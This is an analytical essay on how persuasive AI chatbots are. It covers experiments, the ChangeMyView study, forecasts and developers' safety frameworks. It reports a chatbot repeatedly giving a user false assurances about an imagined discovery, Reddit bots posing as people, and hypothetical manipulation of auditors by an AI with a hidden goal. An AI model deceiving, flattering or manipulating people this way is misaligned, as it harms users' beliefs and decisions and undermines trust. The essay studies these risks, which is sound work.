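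The 98th-percentile ranking is hard to interpret without a full paper and data. If most commenters rarely win a delta, someone with a modest success rate can rank very high. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies, and many human commenters write two quick sentences without much hope of changing anyone's mind. People who post on ChangeMyView have also invited others to persuade them. Without a detailed analysis, nobody can tell how much the false identities contributed.

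Still, the result suggests that AI can be more persuasive in the world than in a test. When OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments against human ones from the same forum, the model reached about the 78th percentile, according to Linch. It apparently did better with real users. The measures differ, since contractors judge the quality of an argument while users report a change of mind. But one likely reason for the gap is that the Reddit accounts could pretend to be people. Linch argues that this unfair advantage makes the experiment more realistic, because people who use AI to do serious harm will not follow research ethics either.

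### Delusion and attachment after long use

Someone had given each of these persuaders a goal. A different kind of evidence comes from people who used a chatbot for weeks and came to believe or feel something that nobody had asked the chatbot to encourage.

In August 2025, *The New York Times* reported that ChatGPT had persuaded Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lived near Toronto, that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics that could break the internet's security. The newspaper had read the full transcript of the conversation, which began with Brooks's question about pi and lasted about 300 hours over three weeks. Brooks asked more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing it after he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly false.

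Other cases involve emotional attachment. In a 2024 lawsuit against Character.AI, Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots before he died by suicide. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, those shares are about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

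These numbers do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's condition. Among 800 million people, many would have a psychotic episode whether or not they used a chatbot, and people who are already becoming delusional or lonely may talk to one for longer. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people, in which those who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same limitation.

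The Brooks case is more informative than most because the transcript shows how the belief developed. Brooks repeatedly expressed doubt, and the chatbot talked him out of it with false assurances. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, this could count as manipulation whether or not anyone intended it. The likely cause is training that rewards replies people approve of, as in Williams and colleagues' experiment with simulated users. The case shows that a chatbot can produce a strong false belief without anyone asking it to, but one transcript cannot show how often this happens.

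Brooks also spent 300 hours with the chatbot, so it did not face the campaigns' main obstacle, which was getting people's attention. Neither a single short test conversation nor a count of replies to a political text would have revealed the problem.

### How many people ask chatbots about politics

People rarely discuss politics with chatbots. Anthropic found that elections accounted for less than 0.5% of Claude's use in 2024, though the share rose to a little over 1% just before the US election.

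A small share of chatbot use can still involve many voters as they decide how to vote. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 people in the UK for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* and found that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. A biased answer could influence these voters even though they were only looking for information.

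People may also see AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot, and counts of political conversations with chatbots would miss this exposure. Gehrke's *What Happened When Voters Used AI Search in the Texas Senate Primaries* reports that 44% of voters searched Google for information at least once before voting in 2024. AI answers now appear above the ordinary results and often fill the first screen of a phone. Campaigns have begun to adapt. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to put clearer policy information on their websites, because chatbots draw on those sites to answer voters.

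### Do AI labels weaken a message?

Many Americans say they distrust AI in politics. In a Marist survey cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 85% expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms. At least 29 states have laws that restrict or prohibit AI in campaign ads. If distrust protects people, telling them that a message came from an AI should make it less persuasive.

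In experiments with written arguments, labeling a message as AI-generated has not made it less persuasive. For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds.

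In conversation, labelling an AI as an AI may even make it more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many people assume that a chatbot's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it. Exercise timing is a low-stakes subject, and people may defend their political views harder.

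These results are more consistent with the surveys than they first appear. Labelling a video of a politician as AI-generated damages its credibility much more than labelling an argument does, because people learn that the event in the video never happened but have no reason to think the argument's facts are wrong. Even so, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor told Axios that a video's emotional effect can persist after people recognise that it is synthetic (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026). Labels are probably worth having because people are entitled to know what they are watching, but they are a weak defence against persuasive text.

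### The dispute over missing effects

Tadepalli, Simon and Linch all argue that AI persuasion is weaker in practice than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli argues that every campaign and intelligence agency has had access to persuasive technology, so if it worked, someone should have used it successfully by now. On this account, persuasion is unusually easy in the experiments because people who volunteer to discuss an issue probably do not feel strongly about it and tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. Simon puts more emphasis on the need to get people's attention first. Linch gives more weight to the small effects seen in practice than to the experiments, but adds that both may understate what current models could do with better prompting.

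This argument is good for political campaigns and propaganda, where the response rates and engagement figures support it, but less convincing for persuasive skill. Suppose there is a 5% chance of seeing a clear effect in the midterm results if laboratory skill carries over fully, and a 1% chance if it does not carry over at all. Seeing no effect then multiplies the odds that it carries over by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96, so someone who thought this was 50% likely should lower their estimate only to 49%. These numbers are invented, but so few voters currently talk to a chatbot that the chance of a visible effect must be low either way.

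Campaigns have also had little time to learn how to use AI persuasion. In 2024, three US presidential candidates offered voters chatbot versions of themselves, and a candidate for Pennsylvania's legislature used a synthetic robocaller, according to the Social Science Research Council. None of them won. Experiments with texting by AI agents became common only in the 2026 campaign. New campaign methods often take several elections to refine, but that is no reason to expect this one to succeed eventually.

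People who worry about more capable systems also expect other forms of influence. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that an AI could work on a person's allies, constituents and social media feed as well as on the person, who might be unable to avoid it. Tadepalli leaves out some of these cases, such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, because the experiments did not test them. The two sides therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest, since the experiments measured what strangers with chatbots achieved in 2026, while the worry is about what a trusted and widely used system might do later.

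Gradual influence would be very hard to detect from outside. Suppose an assistant moved its users' opinion on some issue by 0.1 points a month, or 1.2 points over a year. If opinions were as spread out as in the earlier railway example, the difference between two surveys of 2,000 people, one at each end of the year, would have a margin of error of about 1.7 points. The surveys also could not separate the assistant's effect from that of a year of news.

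But the reply to the sceptics predicts no visible evidence, so the lack of such evidence doesn't support it. It has to be tested in other ways, and developers are in the best position to do this. They could randomly assign users to different versions of a model, ask for consent to survey them months later, and compare the groups' opinions. With 100,000 users in each group, the margin of error would be about a quarter of a percentage point.

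## Whether today's persuasion tests limit what later systems could do

In the 2025 experiments on UK political issues, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved people by 11.76 points on average, more than any other model without extra training in persuasion. A score like this leaves three separate questions open: whether GPT-4o itself can do better, whether later models will do much better, and whether AI persuasion can do more harm than the score implies. Even if a model is already at its best, its successor next year might be much stronger. A model that scores poorly with strangers might still do great damage to someone who talks to it every night.

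### Whether the tested model could do better

A test score shows that a model can be at least that persuasive with those people under those conditions. Better elicitation often reveals more ability. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the best combination of model, prompt, training and personal details in their 2025 data. That is 35% above GPT-4o's average and did not require a new generation of models.

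Searching for the best combination can also exaggerate a model's skill. If eight prompts were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 1 point, the best-looking prompt would, by chance, seem about 1.4 points better than it was. The researchers avoided this by choosing the combination with one part of their data and measuring its effect in another.

Testers who use a single prompt can get the direction of progress wrong. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-4.1, with the plain prompt but lower with the factual one. Neither comparison is exact, because the two models were tested on different participants. Still, a developer who used only the factual prompt would probably have concluded that persuasiveness had stopped growing. Every model in the 2026 policy contests, including GPT-5.4, had a factual prompt. If GPT-5.4 shares GPT-5's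 weakness with factual prompts, those contests understated its persuasiveness.

Ethics also limits what researchers can try. They need people's consent, and they can't have a chatbot impersonate a participant's sister or spend a month making someone dependent on it. Linch reports that people who work on these experiments see ethical and practical limits as one reason tests understate what models can do. Fraud depends on false claims, so a test without deception leaves out most of the skill a fraudster needs.

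The UK AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from the 2026 contests, which limits what outsiders can check. The transcripts often contain personal data, and Hackenburg and colleagues add that transcripts marked with how much each person was persuaded could help someone train a more persuasive model. Withholding them is sensible, but a company or criminal group with its own chatbot can collect similar records, so the best-trained persuasive models may not be the ones that researchers test.

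The conversations are also short. A typical one in the 2026 policy contests lasted 14 minutes, whereas Allan Brooks's belief in his mathematical discovery developed over about 300 hours. A model that remembers earlier conversations can learn which arguments a person rejects and wait for a better moment, which it can't do in a single session.

Restricting the tests to text may matter less than it seems. Hackenburg and colleagues point to large studies in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text and skilled listening added nothing to the effect of a video conversation. A voice matters more when it changes who the listener thinks is speaking. A cloned voice could make a stranger sound like the listener's colleague or daughter, but all the AI persuaders in the contests were strangers.

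Other features of these experiments, such as participants' politeness, raise the score instead. A model that shifts paid volunteers' views by 12 points may not persuade people who never wanted the conversation at all.

### OpenAI's ChangeMyView test

OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a public report on that model's safety tests, put GPT-4o at the 78th percentile in OpenAI's ChangeMyView test. The figure reported from Reddit itself was the 98th percentile. Linch treats the gap as a sign of weak elicitation, meaning that OpenAI's test did not bring out the model's full persuasive ability.

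The two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI's figure is the chance that a randomly chosen AI reply is rated higher than a randomly chosen human reply. The Reddit figure ranks the accounts against other users, and a user's record combines many replies. Averages vary less than single replies, so a modest advantage per reply can put an account near the top of the ranking.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose ratings of single replies follow bell curves with the same spread for people and AI. To win 78% of random pairings, the AI's average reply must be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average human reply. If users' long-run averages have half the spread of single replies, the AI is about 2.2 standard deviations above the average user, between the 98th and 99th percentiles. The same skill could therefore produce both figures, even without the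 invented identities on Reddit or the difference between contractors and users as judges.

The Reddit result does not show that GPT-4o passed the 95th percentile, above which OpenAI described results as clearly superhuman. On OpenAI's scale, reaching the 95th percentile means beating a human reply 19 times out of 20. By the same calculation, the average AI reply would have to be 2.3 standard deviations better than the average human one, which is more than twice GPT-4o's lead.

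### What 100 times the computation might add

Whether later models will be much more persuasive is a question about trends, and the 2025 experiments offer a simple way to extrapolate:

*forecast effect = current effect + gain per tenfold increase × log₁₀(increase in computation)*

The curve for all 17 models rises by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. For a successor to GPT-4o trained with a hundred times as much computation, or two tenfold increases, the forecast is 11.76 + 1.59 × 2, or about 14.9 points. That is 3.2 points, or 27%, more than GPT-4o. An increase of this size would take about three years if training computation grew four- or fivefold a year.

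The forecast depends on which models supply the trend. The ranges below come from the 95% intervals for each slope.

| Models behind the trend | Gain from 100 times the computation | Forecast effect | Increase over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 3.2 points (2.1 to 4.3) | 14.9 (13.9 to 16.0) | 27% (18% to 36%) |
| Uniformly trained by the researchers | 3.7 points (2.8 to 4.5) | 15.4 (14.6 to 16.3) | 31% (24% to 38%) |
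| Developers' own releases | 0.6 points (−2.4 to 3.7) | 12.4 (9.4 to 15.5) | 5% (−20% to 31%) |

Even the widest of these ranges is too narrow, because it assumes that the trend continues in a straight line and that the successor inherits whatever made GPT-4o unusually persuasive. Two larger models from the same experiments show the risk of assuming this. By the paper's estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times as much computation as GPT-4o, and Grok-3 about 12 times as much. Starting from GPT-4o's score, the formula predicts 12.9 points for GPT-4.5 and 13.5 for Grok-3, but they scored 10.5 and 9.1.

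Post-training probably explains much of the error. The March 2025 release of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 release. On the curve for all 17 models, a gain of that size would take about 160 times as much computation. If a successor had 100 times the computation and post-training improved it by another 3.5 points, the forecast would rise from 14.9 to 18.4 points. If post-training instead made it 3.5 points less persuasive, the forecast would fall to 11.4, slightly below where GPT-4o started. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that advances are more likely to come from new post-training methods than from scale, but their experiments provide no post-training trend to extrapolate.

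The extrapolation is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much model size alone would add. But it is a poor forecast of how persuasive the next model will be, and it doesn't support the idea that 15 points is a maximum.

### Checking the forecast against the 2026 contests

The AI's effect in the 2026 policy contests was 12.9 points across all the models tested, higher than GPT-4o's 11.76 in 2025 and lower than the forecast of 14.9. The 2025 and 2026 experiments differed in ways that could easily produce an increase of this size, so it may not reflect steady progress along the curve.

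| | 2025 experiments | 2026 policy contests |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 707 in total | Ten, chosen by the elite debaters |
| Prompt | One of eight strategies, at random | Facts and evidence only |
| Control group | No persuasive conversation | A chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic |
| Conversation length | About 9 minutes | About 14 minutes |

The prompt alone could account for the difference between GPT-4o's 2025 result and the 2026 result. In 2025, the factual prompt had an average effect of 10.6 points, 1.2 more than the 9.4 for the average condition. Adding 1.2 to GPT-4o's 11.76 gives about 13.0, almost exactly the 2026 result. This correction is probably too small, because GPT-4o benefited from the factual prompt more than most models did. On this evidence, the 2026 models as a group may have been no more persuasive than GPT-4o was in 2025.

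The other differences are harder to adjust for. The debaters picked positions they expected to argue well, which may have helped the AI too. Each of the ten statements also mentioned a drawback, as in keeping the monarchy "even if it costs taxpayers", and people may be harder to persuade when the statement already includes the main objection.

GPT-4o took part in both sets of experiments, so it can serve as a common reference. Instead of comparing raw scores from different years, one would measure how far a newer model beat GPT-4o in the 2026 contests and add that lead to GPT-4o's score from 2025:

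*newer model on the 2025 scale = 11.76 + (newer model's 2026 effect − GPT-4o's 2026 effect)*

This would cancel out the differences in issues, prompts and control groups, provided they affected both models equally. The overall figure of 12.9 can't be used this way because it averages GPT-4o with the other five models. If all six had equal weight, the average would be 12.9 if every model scored 12.9, which would mean no progress since GPT-4o. It would also be 12.9 if GPT-4o scored about 10.2 and the others each scored about 13.4, a gain of 3.2 points, which is as much as the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

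The reference model also has to be the same in each study. The 2026 paper uses the name "ChatGPT-4o", which does not identify a release, and the two GPT-4o releases in the 2025 experiments differed in persuasiveness by more than the progress the comparison is meant to detect.

The first two contests took place around November 2025, before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so those models can only have taken part later. Hackenburg and colleagues found no meaningful differences between the estimates from their three policy experiments. That is some evidence against a sudden jump in persuasiveness in early 2026, at least with this prompt and in conversations of this length.

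Reading speed may also limit how much persuasion a test of this kind can measure. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply and roughly 1,800 words per conversation. Someone who spent 14 minutes reading at 240 words a minute, without stopping to type, would finish about 3,400, so a later model could deliver at most about twice as much text. If the effect rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, at the rate implied by the test of the restricted AI, doubling the claims would add about 2.6 points. Scores that level off at 15 or 16 points might reflect how fast people read more than how persuasive an AI can be.

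### Newer models compared with Grok 4

Chen and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison between generations. They tested four models in August 2025 and four in November, including Grok 4 both times. The table shows each other model's lead over Grok 4, in percentage points of people won over to the chatbot's side, averaged over the two issues.

| Models | Lead over Grok 4 in August | Lead over Grok 4 in November |
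|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1, then GPT-5 | −0.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, then Gemini 3 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

All three newer models had a larger lead than their predecessors, which suggests that persuasiveness was still rising in late 2025, but the evidence is tentative. Each change in the lead has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, and all three changes depend on the same results for Grok 4, so one unlucky sample would make every newer model look better. The audiences also differed, because the chatbots argued for the same side of an issue with everyone in August but argued against whatever each participant already believed in November.

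The table also doesn't show that bigger models caused the improvement. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so it differs from Gemini 3 in class as well as generation, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the view that the models of mid-2025 had already reached a limit. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that there are hard psychological limits to how far people can be persuaded. Such limits may well exist, but none of these experiments has found one.

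### From average opinions to harm

Even if no later model beats a given score on a persuasion test, that score may not set an upper limit on the harm later models could do. How misleading the score is depends on whether the AI is trying to influence a whole population or one person.

The score is probably too high as a measure of mass influence, because few voters talk to a campaign's chatbot and most of the effect fades. If 2% of an electorate had a conversation like those in the 2026 contests, average opinion would differ by only about 0.04 points some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that online messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. A campaign would gain less by doubling its chatbot's skill than by reaching ten times as many people.

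The effect of using AI also depends on what the AI conversation replaces. If voters would otherwise have talked to nobody, the AI adds its full effect of 12.9 points. If it replaces people as skilled as the elite debaters, it adds only its 4.6-point lead over them. An AI that replaces a dishonest campaigner and argues more honestly might be more persuasive while doing less harm.

The average shift of 12.9 points can greatly understate what might happen to one official, auditor or executive, because someone who needs a single signature cares about how often a person ends up on the other side. Among people in the contests who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the various groups of human persuaders.

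Repeated contact matters even more, and a test with one conversation per person reveals little about what happens after months of it. Suppose one conversation has a 2% chance of persuading an auditor to approve an unsafe system. If that chance is the same each time and the conversations are independent, 50 of them have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But if half of auditors would never agree and the other half have a 4% chance of agreeing each time, the chance for a randomly chosen auditor after 50 conversations is about 44%. A test with one conversation per person would give an average of 2% in both cases.

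An auditor may also be harder to persuade than a volunteer. A volunteer loses nothing by agreeing with a chatbot about the state pension, but an auditor who is persuaded could lose their career. An auditor also knows the subject, and in the 2026 contests the AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Colleagues may notice if the auditor's judgement changes, and a bad argument in the third conversation may put the auditor on guard for the other 47.

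None of this measures the risk to a decision-maker. In a more relevant experiment, professionals would make a series of realistic decisions over several weeks with an AI assistant, and for some of them the assistant would have a hidden goal. This would be expensive, and the researchers would have to deceive participants about the assistant, at least temporarily. Until someone runs experiments like this, a low score in a 14-minute political chat is weak evidence that an attempt to manipulate a decision-maker would fail.

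### How developers use persuasion tests

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have drawn different conclusions about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks from AI. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide whether a model is safe to release. The first version, from December 2023, included persuasion and rated models from low to critical. A model would be critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. OpenAI rated both GPT-4o and o1 as medium, partly because of tests such as the one based on ChangeMyView.

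In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of catastrophic risk in its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework focuses on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. To be tracked, a risk also has to be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

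These criteria fit some kinds of persuasion better than others. A slow change in public opinion is neither immediate nor clearly irreversible, and it is very hard to measure. But a payment to a fraudster or an official's approval of a dangerous project can be immediate and irreversible. OpenAI's other measures work mainly against people who misuse its products. Only the rules for model behaviour directly address a model that manipulates users without being asked.

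Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction that September by adding harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Google DeepMind described the threshold as exploratory and said the addition built on its research into how AI manipulates people.

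Gemini 3 Pro did not reach this threshold, according to the safety report Google published with the model in November 2025. The evidence included the experiment in which it was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a poor way to detect gradual change. Suppose each new model is 2 points more persuasive than the last and the experiment can reliably detect only differences of 4 points or more. After five generations, the models would be 10 points more persuasive, but most of the comparisons would have found no significant difference. Testing every new model against the same old one would reveal the trend, as long as the old model remained available.

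OpenAI and Google have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore has to consider manipulation regardless of its own framework, although the Code leaves developers considerable freedom in how they measure it.

### What the thresholds assume about propensity

Both companies' thresholds are about what a model could achieve if somebody used it to persuade people. This in effect means assuming that the model always tries, because a propagandist or fraudster supplies the motive. That looks like the most cautious assumption possible, since no model can try more than 100% of the time.

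For deliberate misuse, how realistic the assumption is depends on how often the model complies. On extreme topics, the assumption greatly overstates what a propagandist could get with a plain request from the recent GPT and Claude models that Kowal and colleagues tested. It was much closer to the truth for Gemini 3 Pro, which complied without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat a model's safeguards). Because refusals gave little protection, the argument that Gemini 3 Pro was safe from this kind of misuse had to rest mostly on its limited skill and on safeguards outside the model.

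Assuming that a model always complies with requests to manipulate people can still underestimate the number of attempts, because unrequested manipulation has far more opportunities to occur. Suppose 1,000 propagandists each use a model for 100 conversations a day and it always complies, making 100,000 attempts a day. If the same model also has a billion ordinary conversations a day and tries to manipulate the user in 0.1% of them, it makes another million. A developer who considered only the propagandists when judging the model's skill acceptable would have overlooked ten times as many attempts as they counted.

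A threshold for persuasive skill needs a stated propensity to manipulate and a stated number of conversations, because the same persuasion score could be acceptable in one model and far too high in another. Suppose the developer will accept at most 10,000 successful manipulations a day across a billion ordinary conversations. A model that attempts manipulation in 0.1% of them makes a million attempts, so it must succeed no more than 1% of the time. If the propensity is 0.001%, the model makes only 10,000 attempts and would stay within the limit even if every one succeeded.
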